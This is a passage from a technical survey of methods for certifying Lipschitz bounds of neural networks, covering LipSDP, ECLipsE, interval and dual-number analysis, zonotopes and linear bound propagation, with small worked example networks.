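Separate multipliers for the two neurons would not tighten the bound for B. Suppose each neuron passes on its whole change, so v = (d, −d). This satisfies both quadratic constraints and changes B's output by 2d, so ρ can't be below 4. In A the same v changes the output by 0. The LipSDP bound therefore reflects the misalignment of A's layers, but not the fact that B's two neurons are never active on the same input.

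LipSDP cannot account for this because its program does not include the biases. Changing B's second neuron to ReLU(−x + 0.1) raises the true constant to 2 but leaves the weights the same. LipSDP therefore solves the same program for both networks, and its bound must be at least 2 to be valid for both.

The looseness from ignoring biases grows with the width of the network. A network with 20 hidden neurons ReLU(x + bᵢ), ten with output weight 1 and ten with output weight −1, is constant if all the biases are equal, because the two groups cancel. If the neurons with positive output weights activate first as x increases, the slope reaches 10 before the others reduce it. In both cases the product bound is 20 and the LipSDP bound is 10. Kuang and colleagues prove more generally that changing only the biases can move the true Lipschitz constant between 0 and a value proportional to the width.

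### One multiplier per neuron or per layer

Fazlyab and colleagues offer versions of LipSDP that include LipSDP-Neuron, with one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, with one per layer, which is faster but usually looser. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), the product bound is about 5.10, LipSDP-Layer gives 3.05 and LipSDP-Neuron gives 3. The function equals ReLU(x), so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Suitable biases would raise the constant to 3, however, so 3 is the tightest bound possible for a method that ignores biases.

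Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP-Neuron on networks with five hidden layers, trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and it gave tighter bounds than the two earlier methods they compared it with. They also conclude that the true constants are very close to what they call the naive lower bound, the norm of the matrix product with every gate set to 1. For ReLU networks this number can exceed the true constant, and for B it is 2, twice the true value. It is still a lower bound on LipSDP's answer, because the quadratic constraints always allow every neuron to pass on its whole change. The MNIST results therefore show that LipSDP's bounds were close to the smallest it could give on those networks. Only a comparison with exact values can show how close those bounds are to the true constants.

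The method gives a bound in the ℓ2 norm, which has to be converted if the input is measured in another norm. The ℓ2 norm of a vector with n entries is at most √n times its largest absolute entry, so an ℓ2 bound of 10 for a 784-pixel image becomes an ℓ∞ bound of 280. Later work formulated semidefinite programs for ℓ∞ directly.

### The error in the most accurate version

The original paper has a third version, LipSDP-Network, which also has a multiplier for every pair of neurons. Its matrix T can contain terms of the form

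$$\lambda_{ij}(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top,\qquad \lambda_{ij}\ge 0,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The paper presented it as the most accurate of the three. It isn't sound.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed this with a network of two tanh neurons,

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5,$$

which follows the cosine to within 0.0843 between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both of its pre-activations change by the same amount when x changes, so u₁ − u₂ = 0. The extra pair term in LipSDP-Network asserts that

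$$(v_1-v_2)\big((u_1-u_2)-(v_1-v_2)\big)\ge 0 ,$$

and with u₁ = u₂ this says −(v₁ − v₂)² ≥ 0. The program then treats v₁ and v₂ as equal. The output depends only on their difference, so the program certifies any positive number as a Lipschitz bound, however small.

The error is in a lemma that extends slope restriction to pairs of neurons. All neurons have the same activation function, so for a single input to the network, the values of two neurons are two points on the same curve, and the slope between those points is between 0 and 1. But a Lipschitz bound involves two inputs, so the program needs a constraint on how the neurons' outputs change from one input to the other. The change in a neuron's output depends on where its pre-activation started, so two neurons that start at different pre-activations can respond differently to the same change. Near x = 1, for example, one of the tanh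 neurons is at its steepest and the other is almost flat.

Pauli and colleagues also refute the lemma directly for ReLU. Let one neuron's pre-activation go from −1.5 to 0 and the other's from 0 to 1. The changes are u = (1.5, 1) and v = (0, 1), so the pair term is (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5, when the lemma requires it to be at least 0. (Doubled, as in the matrix inequality, it is −3. The paper prints −2, but only the sign matters.)

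Dropping the pair terms and keeping T diagonal repairs the program. On the cosine-like network, the repaired program gives a bound of 1, which is valid and close to the true Lipschitz constant of 0.93. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer always used diagonal multipliers, so their results still hold, but the original paper's claims about the accuracy of LipSDP-Network do not. Later papers on LipSDP, such as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025), state the theorem with a diagonal T and cite the counterexample.

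### Deep networks

With more layers, LipSDP writes one quadratic constraint per neuron and puts all of them into one matrix, with a row for every input and every hidden neuron. The cost of the program grows quickly with the size of this matrix. For one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues report these times on a desktop-class machine:

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
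| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

LipSDP-Neuron took about 140 times as long with six times as many neurons, slightly less than cubic growth. Small reward models for control tasks are well within this range, since those that Christiano and colleagues trained for simulated robots had 128 hidden neurons. Semidefinite programs of this kind can be solved in polynomial time, although some papers describe the running time as exponential in depth. But when the polynomial has a high power, the running time soon becomes impractical as networks grow.

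The same paper reports computing a bound for a network with 500 layers and 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes. Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers, ran LipSDP-Neuron on each piece and multiplied the results. The bound is sound, but it multiplies across every cut, as the product bound does across every layer. If each of the 100 factors were 10 percent too high, their product would be almost 14,000 times too high.

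The structure of the matrix allows a better way to split the problem. Each neuron's constraint involves only its own layer and the one before it, so the nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal and directly beside it. This pattern, an example of chordal sparsity, lets a solver replace the condition on the one large matrix with conditions on small overlapping ones without loosening the bound. However, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that the small conditions still have to be solved together and that their number grows with depth.

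ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, solves for one layer at a time. After layer i it keeps a matrix $M_i$ with the following meaning: to change that layer's outputs by v, the network's input must change by at least $\sqrt{v^\top M_iv}$. It starts from $M_0=I$, and for ReLU the update is

$$M_i=\Lambda_i-\tfrac14\,\Lambda_iW_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\Lambda_i ,$$

where $\Lambda_i$ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers chosen so that $M_i$ has only positive eigenvalues. To derive the update, one adds the layer's quadratic constraint to the statement for the previous layer and takes the worst case over the previous layer's change. After the last hidden layer, the bound is $L=\sqrt{c^\top M_d^{-1}c}$.

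Each $\Lambda_i$ comes from a small semidefinite program that involves only the weights on either side of layer i. The total time grows linearly with depth, and the memory needed doesn't grow with depth. The recursion by itself doesn't loosen the bound relative to LipSDP, but the result can be looser because ECLipsE fixes each layer's multipliers before processing the later layers. According to Wang and colleagues, ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in practice.

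ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small programs with a formula, $\Lambda_i=\lambda_iI$ with $\lambda_i=2/\|W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\|_2$. This gives λ = 1 for both A and B. That is the best choice for B, whose bound is again 2. For A, the bound is √(2/λ) for any λ below 2, so the small program raises λ towards 2 and brings the bound towards the true value of 1, while the formula gives √2. The formula does not use the next layer's weights, which make A insensitive.

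### Local slope ranges

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, adapted the method to bounds that hold only in a ball around one input. Inside a small ball, many neurons can't switch on or off, and their gates are known exactly. The algorithm finds these neurons as it moves through the layers:

1. It uses $M_{i-1}$ to bound how fast each pre-activation in layer i can change. For a neuron with incoming weights w, the bound is $\sqrt{w^\top M_{i-1}^{-1}w}$.
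2. It evaluates the network at the centre of the ball. Each pre-activation can then differ from its central value by at most this bound times the radius.
3. It narrows the neuron's slope range to match. A ReLU whose pre-activation stays positive has slope exactly 1, one whose pre-activation stays negative has slope exactly 0, and only the rest keep the full range from 0 to 1.
4. It chooses the multipliers with these ranges, computes $M_i$ and moves to the next layer.

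This makes the bound depend on the biases again, because they help determine the pre-activations at the centre. For B in the ball of radius 0.5 around x = 1, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so the bound is exactly 1. For a ball around 0, the bound remains 2, however small the ball is.

The algorithm has three variants. Acc uses one multiplier per neuron, Fast uses one per layer, and CF uses a closed formula like that of ECLipsE-Fast. Xu and Sivaranjani compared them with other methods on random networks with five inputs and two outputs, in a ball of radius 1. On ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer, Acc and LipSDP-Neuron were among the tightest methods, but LipSDP-Neuron's running time rose steeply with depth, while Acc's rose linearly.

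On networks of 30 to 70 layers with 60 to 120 neurons per layer, ordinary LipSDP exceeded the one-hour limit, so it was run on ten-layer pieces of each network instead. The bound from Acc was more than 10⁷ times tighter than the bound from this split version of LipSDP-Neuron on a network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, and more than 10⁹ times tighter on one with 60 layers of 120. These factors somewhat overstate the local method's advantage, because its bound covers only one ball while the LipSDP bound covers all inputs, and splitting the networks had already loosened the LipSDP bound.

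A more informative experiment varied the radius of the ball for a leaky-ReLU network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The gradient norm at the centre, which is a lower bound on the local constant, was 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125, the certified bounds fell from many orders of magnitude above this gradient norm to nearly equal to it, with a sharp drop at radius 1/25 for Acc and 1/125 for Fast. An exact answer is expected when a ball is so small that no neuron can switch, because the network is linear inside it. The experiment is still useful because it shows that such balls can be certified in a network this deep. The weights were random, though, and trained weights may behave differently.

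The gain was much smaller on an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, which had been trained to have small derivatives. A bound on the Lipschitz constant also gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the predicted digit. On average, the local bounds gave a radius 6.14 times larger than the product bound of 236 did.

### Bounds without semidefinite programs

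In 2026, Kuang and colleagues asked how much of the improvement over the product bound really needs a semidefinite program. ReLU satisfies ReLU(λx) = λReLU(x) for every positive λ, so dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and multiplying its outgoing weights by λ leaves the network's function unchanged. The product bound does change. For example,

$$0.001\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)+1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.001x)$$

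has a product bound of about a million. Rescaling both neurons turns it into ReLU(x) + ReLU(x), whose product bound is 2, the true constant. LipSDP-Neuron finds the right scales automatically through its multipliers.

Kuang and colleagues instead minimized the product bound over all such rescalings with an ordinary optimizer. For other activations with slopes between −1 and 1, the same rescaled product is a valid bound even though the network itself can't be rescaled, because diagonal matrices can be multiplied in any order. On a three-layer ReLU network of width 100 trained on MNIST, they obtained:

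| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not reported |
| Rescaled product bound | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling thus achieved 54 percent of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues add that the remaining gap nearly disappears on some networks, such as those trained with adaptive optimizers. One MNIST network is weak evidence for how much time rescaling saves in general. Rescaling also does not improve the bound for some networks. For example, network A's two neurons are already balanced, so its rescaled bound stays at 2, whereas LipSDP reaches 1 because it also uses the constraint that a gate is never negative.

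Other methods keep LipSDP's matrix inequality but avoid the usual solvers. Wang and colleagues review several closed-form versions of ECLipsE-Fast, some of which choose the multipliers using Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds a matrix's eigenvalues by sums along its rows. These often give tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast with about the same amount of computation. They also cover EP-LipSDP, which rewrites the program as an eigenvalue problem that gradient-type methods can handle with far less memory. Its optimum equals LipSDP's, but a gradient method may stop well short of it. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, LipDiff, a method built on this approach, gave the loosest bounds on the small networks and was looser than the product bound on the large ones.

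How a method splits the network matters as much as which solver it uses. Ul Abdeen and colleagues show that if each layer has its own independent semidefinite program, and the only property of the activation used is that it never increases distances, the optimal value for each layer is the square of its spectral norm. Multiplying the layers' bounds then gives the product bound again. ECLipsE avoids this by passing the next layer a matrix $M_i$ that encodes which directions are easy to reach.

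### Activations that sort

Some networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants use MaxMin, an activation that takes its inputs in pairs and outputs the larger and the smaller of each pair. MaxMin never increases ℓ2 distances, so its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP can't handle it directly, because each output depends on two inputs and so has no single slope.

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, first tried writing MaxMin with ReLUs:

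$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad \min(x_1,x_2)=x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

LipSDP then gives ρ = 2, a bound of √2. The cause is the same as in B. The two pre-activations are mirror images, so only one neuron can be on at a time, but the constraints allow both to be on. With both on, each output equals x₁, so changing x₁ alone changes the output vector by √2 times as much.

They replace the slope constraint with two facts about sorting: it never increases the distance between two vectors, and it leaves the sum of a vector's entries unchanged. Both facts can be written as quadratic constraints, so the rest of LipSDP still applies, and the method gives MaxMin its correct Lipschitz constant of 1. The same approach works for GroupSort, which sorts larger groups, and for Householder activations, which reflect some inputs in a learned plane and leave the others unchanged.

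## Interval arithmetic applied to derivatives

Interval arithmetic gives a local Lipschitz bound without an optimization solver. It computes a gradient with an interval in place of each number. The input becomes a box, and each partial derivative becomes a range that contains its values at every input in the box. The calculation takes only a few times as long as an ordinary gradient, so it works on networks with tens of thousands of neurons. However, the ranges can be much too wide, especially in deep networks.

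### The forward and backward passes

The forward pass, known as interval bound propagation, encloses every pre-activation in an interval. If a layer's input intervals have midpoints m and half-widths r, its pre-activation intervals have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which is the input to the next layer. As in ECLipsE-Gen-Local, an interval that excludes zero fixes the neuron's gate at 0 or 1, and the other gates keep the full range [0, 1].

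The backward pass starts from the output weights and multiplies by gates and weight matrices, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input:

$$[J]=c^\top G_dW_d\,G_{d-1}W_{d-1}\cdots G_1W_1 .$$

Here $G_i$ is the diagonal matrix of gate intervals in layer i. The sum of [a, b] and [p, q] is [a + p, b + q], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ap, aq, bp and bq. Applying these rules gives one interval $[l_k,u_k]$ for each input. By the chain-rule inclusion, these intervals enclose every entry of the generalized Jacobian at every point of the box.

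The largest absolute value in each interval is $s_k=\max(|l_k|,|u_k|)$, and the dual norm of the vector $s$ is a certified bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

On the interval [−1, 1], the pre-activations of networks A and B are x and −x, and both range over [−1, 1]. The forward pass therefore leaves both gates at [0, 1]. The backward pass gives

$$A:\ [0,1]-[0,1]=[-1,1],\qquad B:\ [0,1]+[0,1]=[0,2].$$

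The chain rule allows these ranges at zero. They give an exact bound of 1 for A and a loose bound of 2 for B. On [0.5, 1.5] both gates are fixed, so both bounds are exact.

### How intervals lose precision

An interval gives the range of a number but not how that number depends on others, so for B the arithmetic allows both gates to be 1 at once.

The forward pass has the same problem. Consider

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(5-x)-9\big),$$

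which equals 1 everywhere on [−1, 1]. The inner neurons both have outputs in [4, 6], so interval arithmetic puts the outer pre-activation in [−1, 3], although it is always 1. The outer gate stays at [0, 1] when it should be 1. The backward pass then gives each inner neuron a derivative in [0, 1] and subtracts one interval from the other, which produces [−1, 1]. The bound is 1, but the true constant is 0.

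Interval matrix products, unlike ordinary ones, also depend on the order in which we carry out the multiplications. If we start from the input side, the two inner contributions, 1 and −1, cancel before we multiply by the uncertain gate, and the result is exactly 0.

The bound loosens a third time when the method takes the norm, because a box of derivatives can have corners that are not gradients of the function. For example, the gradients of max(x₁, x₂) lie on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the function has ℓ2 Lipschitz constant 1. Interval arithmetic encloses that segment in a square whose corner at (1, 1) gives a bound of √2.

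These errors compound with depth. Suppose we chain ten copies of B, feeding each one's output into the next. The value stays in [−1, 1] at every stage, so each copy has a derivative interval of [0, 2]. The bound for the chain is therefore 2¹⁰ = 1,024, although the chain still computes x. In trained networks, the forward intervals also tend to widen from layer to layer, which leaves more gates undecided in the later layers.

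If few gates are fixed, interval arithmetic can do worse than the product bound. Take four ReLU layers, each with the weight matrix

$$H=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix},$$

output weights (1, 1) and every gate at [0, 1]. The interval bound is about 14.1 under the ℓ2 norm, while the product bound is about 5.7. Both are sound, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the smaller.

### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

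*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lip, which uses pre-activation intervals to sort neurons into always on, always off and may switch. Always-on neurons contribute a fixed amount to each derivative, and always-off neurons contribute nothing. For a neuron that may switch, Fast-Lip adds any positive contribution to the derivative's upper limit only and any negative contribution to its lower limit only. The pre-activation intervals can come from linear bounds, which are usually tighter than plain interval propagation.

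Fast-Lip was designed to certify classifications. Suppose a classifier scores one label 6 points above another, and the difference between the scores has a certified local Lipschitz constant of 20 in a ball of radius 0.1 around the input. With that constant, reversing the order of the labels would take a move of at least 6/20 = 0.3, but the constant is certified only for moves of up to 0.1, so the certified radius is 0.1. A larger ball allows a larger radius, but it also leaves more gates undecided and raises the bound. Finding the best certificate therefore requires trying several ball sizes.

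RecurJac, which Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh introduced in 2019, recovers some of the lost cancellation. It also works back from the output, but it checks the sign of each derivative interval before multiplying. If the output never falls when a certain neuron's output rises, RecurJac can find the upper limit of a derivative by setting that neuron's gate to 1 where the incoming weight is positive and to 0 where it is negative. With the gate fixed, it can merge the weight matrices on either side into one and continue from the layer above. When the sign is unknown, it uses intervals.

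In the example with the constant output, both inner neurons have derivatives in [0, 1], so their signs are known, and their gates are 1. RecurJac merges the two weight layers, so the contributions 1 and −1 cancel and the bound is 0, which is correct. RecurJac takes more computation than Fast-Lip but also covers activations other than ReLU. According to *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, RecurJac is tailored to fully connected networks and can't handle programs that multiply or divide one variable by another.

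### DeepJ

DeepJ, the tool introduced in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, removes this restriction and needs only a forward pass. It is based on dual numbers, which have the form a + bε, where a is a value, b is its derivative and ε is a symbol with ε² = 0. The usual rules of algebra then produce the rules of calculus. For example,

$$(a+b\varepsilon)(p+q\varepsilon)=ap+(aq+bp)\,\varepsilon ,$$

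and the coefficient of ε is the product rule. DeepJ replaces a and b with intervals, so every quantity in the program carries a range of values and a range of derivatives.

The program implements functions with kinks as branches. ReLU, for instance, returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If the value interval allows only one branch, DeepJ uses that branch. Otherwise it evaluates both and takes the smallest intervals that contain both results. For ReLU on [−1, 1], this gives the derivative interval [0, 1].

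One of the paper's examples adjusts the contrast of a two-pixel image before passing it to a small tanh network. A pixel x becomes

$$x'=\max\Big(0,\ \min\Big(1,\ \frac{x-0.5\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)\Big),$$

where the amount of contrast α lies in [0, 0.1]. For a pixel of 0.95, interval arithmetic puts the fraction in [0.9, 1.05] and its derivative with respect to α in [0.4, 0.62]. The value might exceed 1, where the minimum makes the output constant, so DeepJ widens the derivative interval to [0, 0.62]. The true derivative of the fraction lies between 0.45 and about 0.56, and its value reaches 1 only at α = 0.1. Both intervals are too wide because α appears in the numerator and the denominator, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent. For the whole network, DeepJ certifies a constant of 0.84 under the ℓ∞ norm. Working out the derivatives directly gives about 0.43,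 so the bound is roughly twice the true constant, even with just two pixels and four neurons.

The paper's soundness theorem states that the interval matrix DeepJ computes contains the generalized Jacobian at every point in the input box. The theorem relies on Clarke's inclusions for sums, products and quotients, and on a separate rule for branches, which requires the two branches to agree wherever the program switches between them. No algorithm can check this for every program, so the programmer has to ensure it. The bound can be wrong if the branches disagree. For example, if a function returns 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise, both branches have derivative 0, so the calculation gives a Lipschitz bound of 0 even though the function jumps at x = 0.

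As with automatic differentiation, the result depends on how the programmer writes the function. DeepJ gives [0, 2] on any interval around zero if the programmer writes B as a difference of two ReLUs, but exactly 1 if the programmer writes B as a single branch that returns x in either case.

DeepJ can analyse general programs, so it can bound a network's sensitivity to a realistic change in the image, such as haze or rotation. Haze of amount α turns a pixel x into (1 − α)x + α. Rotation is harder, because each new pixel is a weighted average of nearby old ones, and the formula has kinks where the set of nearby pixels changes. The resulting constant bounds how much the network's outputs can change per unit of haze or per radian, for one particular image. It doesn't cover other changes to the pixels.

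DeepJ needs one pass for each input variable, although the value intervals are the same in every pass. Haze needs one pass, and haze followed by rotation needs two. A bound for arbitrary changes to a 784-pixel image would need 784 passes, while a bound for a reward model that scores a state of twenty numbers would need only twenty. Nested branches can also make the analysis take exponential time, because both sides of each branch may have to be evaluated. In the experiments, this slowed the analysis of rotations beyond about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees.

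The researchers tested DeepJ on ReLU networks for MNIST and for CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The largest network had more than 62,000 neurons. No earlier tool could handle these image changes, so the baseline multiplied DeepJ's bound for the image change by the network's product bound. DeepJ gave a smaller bound than this baseline in every case, often by several orders of magnitude. Splitting the range into 25 pieces and taking the largest bound among them tightened the bounds considerably but took longer. For haze on the largest network, the median time for 100 images rose from about 15 seconds to 6 minutes.

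A bound can be tighter than the product bound and still be too loose to be useful. The plotted bounds for rotation on that network are on the order of a billion per radian or more. A bound of a billion would certify a margin of 10 between two class scores only for rotations of less than a hundred-millionth of a radian. Bounds for small amounts of haze are far lower, on the order of 10 for a medium-sized CIFAR10 network.

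A second experiment used the derivative intervals to look for stationary points, where the derivative is zero. If the interval for a range of inputs excludes zero, that range contains no stationary points. On fully connected networks with three to nine layers, the largest range that DeepJ could certify shrank as depth increased. Deeper networks may have more stationary points, but the widening of the intervals would also shrink the certified range.

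DeepJ also has an optional mode that accounts for rounding errors. It changed the computed bounds by a negligible amount and took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of the dependence that intervals discard. It writes every quantity as a sum

$$c_0+c_1\epsilon_1+c_2\epsilon_2+\cdots ,\qquad \epsilon_i\in[-1,1],$$

in which the noise terms $\epsilon_i$ are shared between quantities. (These have nothing to do with the ε of dual numbers.) An input in [−1, 1] becomes ε₁, so in the example with the constant output the inner neurons are 5 + ε₁ and 5 − ε₁. Their sum is exactly 10, the outer pre-activation is exactly 1, and the bound is 0, as it should be. Zonotopes lose nothing in additions or in multiplications by fixed weights. A nonlinear function needs a straight-line approximation, with a new noise term to cover the error.

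Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation*, applied zonotopes to derivatives. Their method covers smooth functions only, so their networks used SoftPlus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth version of ReLU whose slope is the sigmoid σ(t). With SoftPlus in place of ReLU, B is still exactly x, and its derivative is σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. On [−1, 1] each sigmoid ranges from about 0.27 to 0.73, so intervals give a bound of 1.46. A zonotope can represent the sigmoids as

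$$\sigma(x)=0.5+0.197\,\epsilon_1+0.034\,\epsilon_2,\qquad \sigma(-x)=0.5-0.197\,\epsilon_1+0.034\,\epsilon_3 .$$

The terms in ε₁ cancel, and the bound is about 1.07. The same method would not tighten the bound for the original ReLU version, because a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 inside the interval differs from any straight line by at least 0.5 at some point. Even with the best lines, the two error terms widen the range back to [0, 2].

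Laurel and colleagues compared zonotopes with DeepJ's intervals on MNIST networks, with haze applied to the input images. The three smaller networks had 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and the largest had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. They tested ranges of haze from about 0.00006 to 0.63.

| Network | Largest gain over intervals | Zonotope time per image | Interval time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
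| 3 layers | 6× | 2.8 ms | 2.9 ms |
| 4 layers | 31× | 4.1 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 5 layers | 216× | 5.9 ms | 4.0 ms |
| 4 hidden layers of 1,024 | 11,850× | 580 ms | 120 ms |

Each gain is for the most favourable range of haze, with results averaged over 1,000 images. On the three smaller networks, the advantage peaked at a range of about 0.03, and the two methods gave similar bounds for ranges below 0.001. In a separate test on a small regression network with five inputs, each varying by 0.01 in either direction, zonotopes made the first-derivative intervals 4.2 to 4.8 times narrower on average, which is a more typical gain. The very large ratios mostly reflect how loose interval bounds become in wide or deep networks, and don't measure how close the zonotope bounds are to the true constants.

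Zonotopes still lose precision when two uncertain quantities are multiplied, and derivatives involve many such products. The chain rule, for example, multiplies an activation's slope by the derivative of its input. An ordinary zonotope method approximates the slope and then the product, which adds a second error to the first. Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, introduced Pasado, which approximates the whole expression at once. It fits a plane to the expression's values at sample points by linear regression, then finds the largest distance between the plane and the true expression and widens the result by that amount. Because the regression uses only samples, soundness depends on finding that largest distance, and the paper proves that checking a small set of points, mostly on the boundary, is enough to do so. Pasado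 handles the product and quotient rules the same way.

On the largest convolutional network that Laurel and colleagues tested, Pasado's local Lipschitz bounds were up to 2,750 times tighter than those of the earlier zonotope method. This is again a best case, and it can't be multiplied by the earlier factor of 11,850 because that came from a different network. On differential-equation models of climate, chemistry and finance, the average gains were between 1.31 and 2.81 times.

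## Linear relaxations of the backward pass, and branching

Linear bound propagation, developed to bound a network's outputs, encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the previous layer. Unlike interval bounds, this keeps some of the dependence between quantities. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to derivatives and adds branch and bound, which splits a region into cases and bounds each separately.

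### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive. The lowest straight line above ReLU on this range joins the two ends of its graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the graph, so

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

On [−1, 1] the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. No single lower line is best, because α = 0 is exact for negative z and α = 1 is exact for positive z, so software can tune α to tighten the final result. If the range excludes zero, ReLU is linear on it and needs no relaxation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same upper line and also covers the sigmoid, with chords and tangents that depend on which way the curve bends.

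To bound the network's output from above, we write it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. We replace each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is linear in the outputs of the previous layer, so we can repeat the step until only the inputs remain. Over a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, a linear function $a^\top x+b$ is at most $a^\top x_0+b+\varepsilon\|a\|_1$. We get the ranges [l, u] by applying the same procedure to each layer in turn, as if it were the output.

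For example, take network A on [−1, 1]. Each of its neurons outputs a number in [0, 1], so intervals allow A to reach 2. The upper lines give

$$A(x)\le(0.5x+0.5)+(-0.5x+0.5)=1,$$

which is exact. The terms in x cancel because both lines still refer to the same x.

### The backward pass as a second network

Shi and colleagues append the backward pass to the network as a second graph, which ends with the norm of the gradient. Multiplying by the fixed weight matrices is linear, so the only steps that need a relaxation are multiplying by an unknown gate and taking the absolute values in the norm.

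Let J be the derivative of the network's output with respect to one neuron's output, and let g be that neuron's gate. The chain rule needs the product gJ. When g can be anything in [0, 1], the product can be anything between 0 and J, so

$$\min(J,0)\;\le\;gJ\;\le\;\max(J,0).$$

The upper limit is ReLU(J) and the lower limit is −ReLU(−J), so the exact envelope of the product is a pair of ReLU functions. If J has a known sign, both limits are linear. If J lies in [L, U] with L negative and U positive, a straight line has to replace each of them:

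$$\frac{L\,(U-J)}{U-L}\;\le\;gJ\;\le\;\frac{U\,(J-L)}{U-L}.$$

For J in [−1.5, 1.5], the lines are 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75. Interval arithmetic uses the range [−1.5, 1.5] whatever J is.

| J | Exact range of gJ | Range between the lines | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | [−1.5, 0] | [−1.5, 0] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| 0 | 0 | [−0.75, 0.75] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| 1.5 | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] |

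Shi and colleagues prove that no other valid lines are as tight. An upper line must be at least 0 at J = L, where the gate may be 0, and at least U at J = U, where the gate may be 1. The line through those two points is therefore lower than any other valid line everywhere between them. A symmetric argument works for the lower line. The theorem concerns one neuron whose gate could take any value regardless of J, and it does not imply that the bound for the whole network is the tightest possible.

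A small network shows what the lines gain. Let

$$f(x)=1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A(x)-0.5)+1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-A(x)),$$

which equals 1.5 times the distance between |x| and 0.5. On [−1, 1] its graph is a W with slopes of ±1.5, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.5. The derivative of f with respect to A is some J in [−1.5, 1.5], and the slope of f is g₁J − g₂J, where g₁ and g₂ are the gates inside A. Intervals put both products in [−1.5, 1.5] and give a bound of 3. The lines give

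$$g_1J-g_2J\;\le\;(0.5J+0.75)-(0.5J-0.75)=1.5 ,$$

and the lower bound is −1.5 by the same calculation, so the result is exact. RecurJac would give 3 here. Shi and colleagues show that it is the special case of their method in which those lines are horizontal.

The norm is the other nonlinear step. Shi and colleagues measure inputs in the ℓ∞ norm, so they must bound the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. They replace each absolute value with the line joining its values at the endpoints of the derivative's interval. For a derivative J in [−1, 3], the line is 0.5J + 1.5, whereas RecurJac would use the constant 3. They then substitute backwards through the appended graph, from the norm through the input layer's derivatives to the output weights. The result is a number because those weights are known.

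For other activations, the gate becomes a slope with its own range, and the envelope becomes a pair of functions shaped like leaky ReLUs, but this still ignores how the slope depends on the input. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) keeps that dependence by bounding the activation's slope with linear functions of the pre-activation. For tanh and sigmoid, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) derives lines for the slope directly, because lines built from separate relaxations of squares and products were too loose. This helps ReLU less, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 and no straight line approximates a jump closely.

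### Splitting gates and splitting inputs

The relaxation doesn't improve the bound for network B. Its J values are the output weights, 1 and −1, so their signs are known and the lines are exact. The slope is still g₁ + g₂ with both gates unknown, which gives a range of [0, 2] and a bound of 2.

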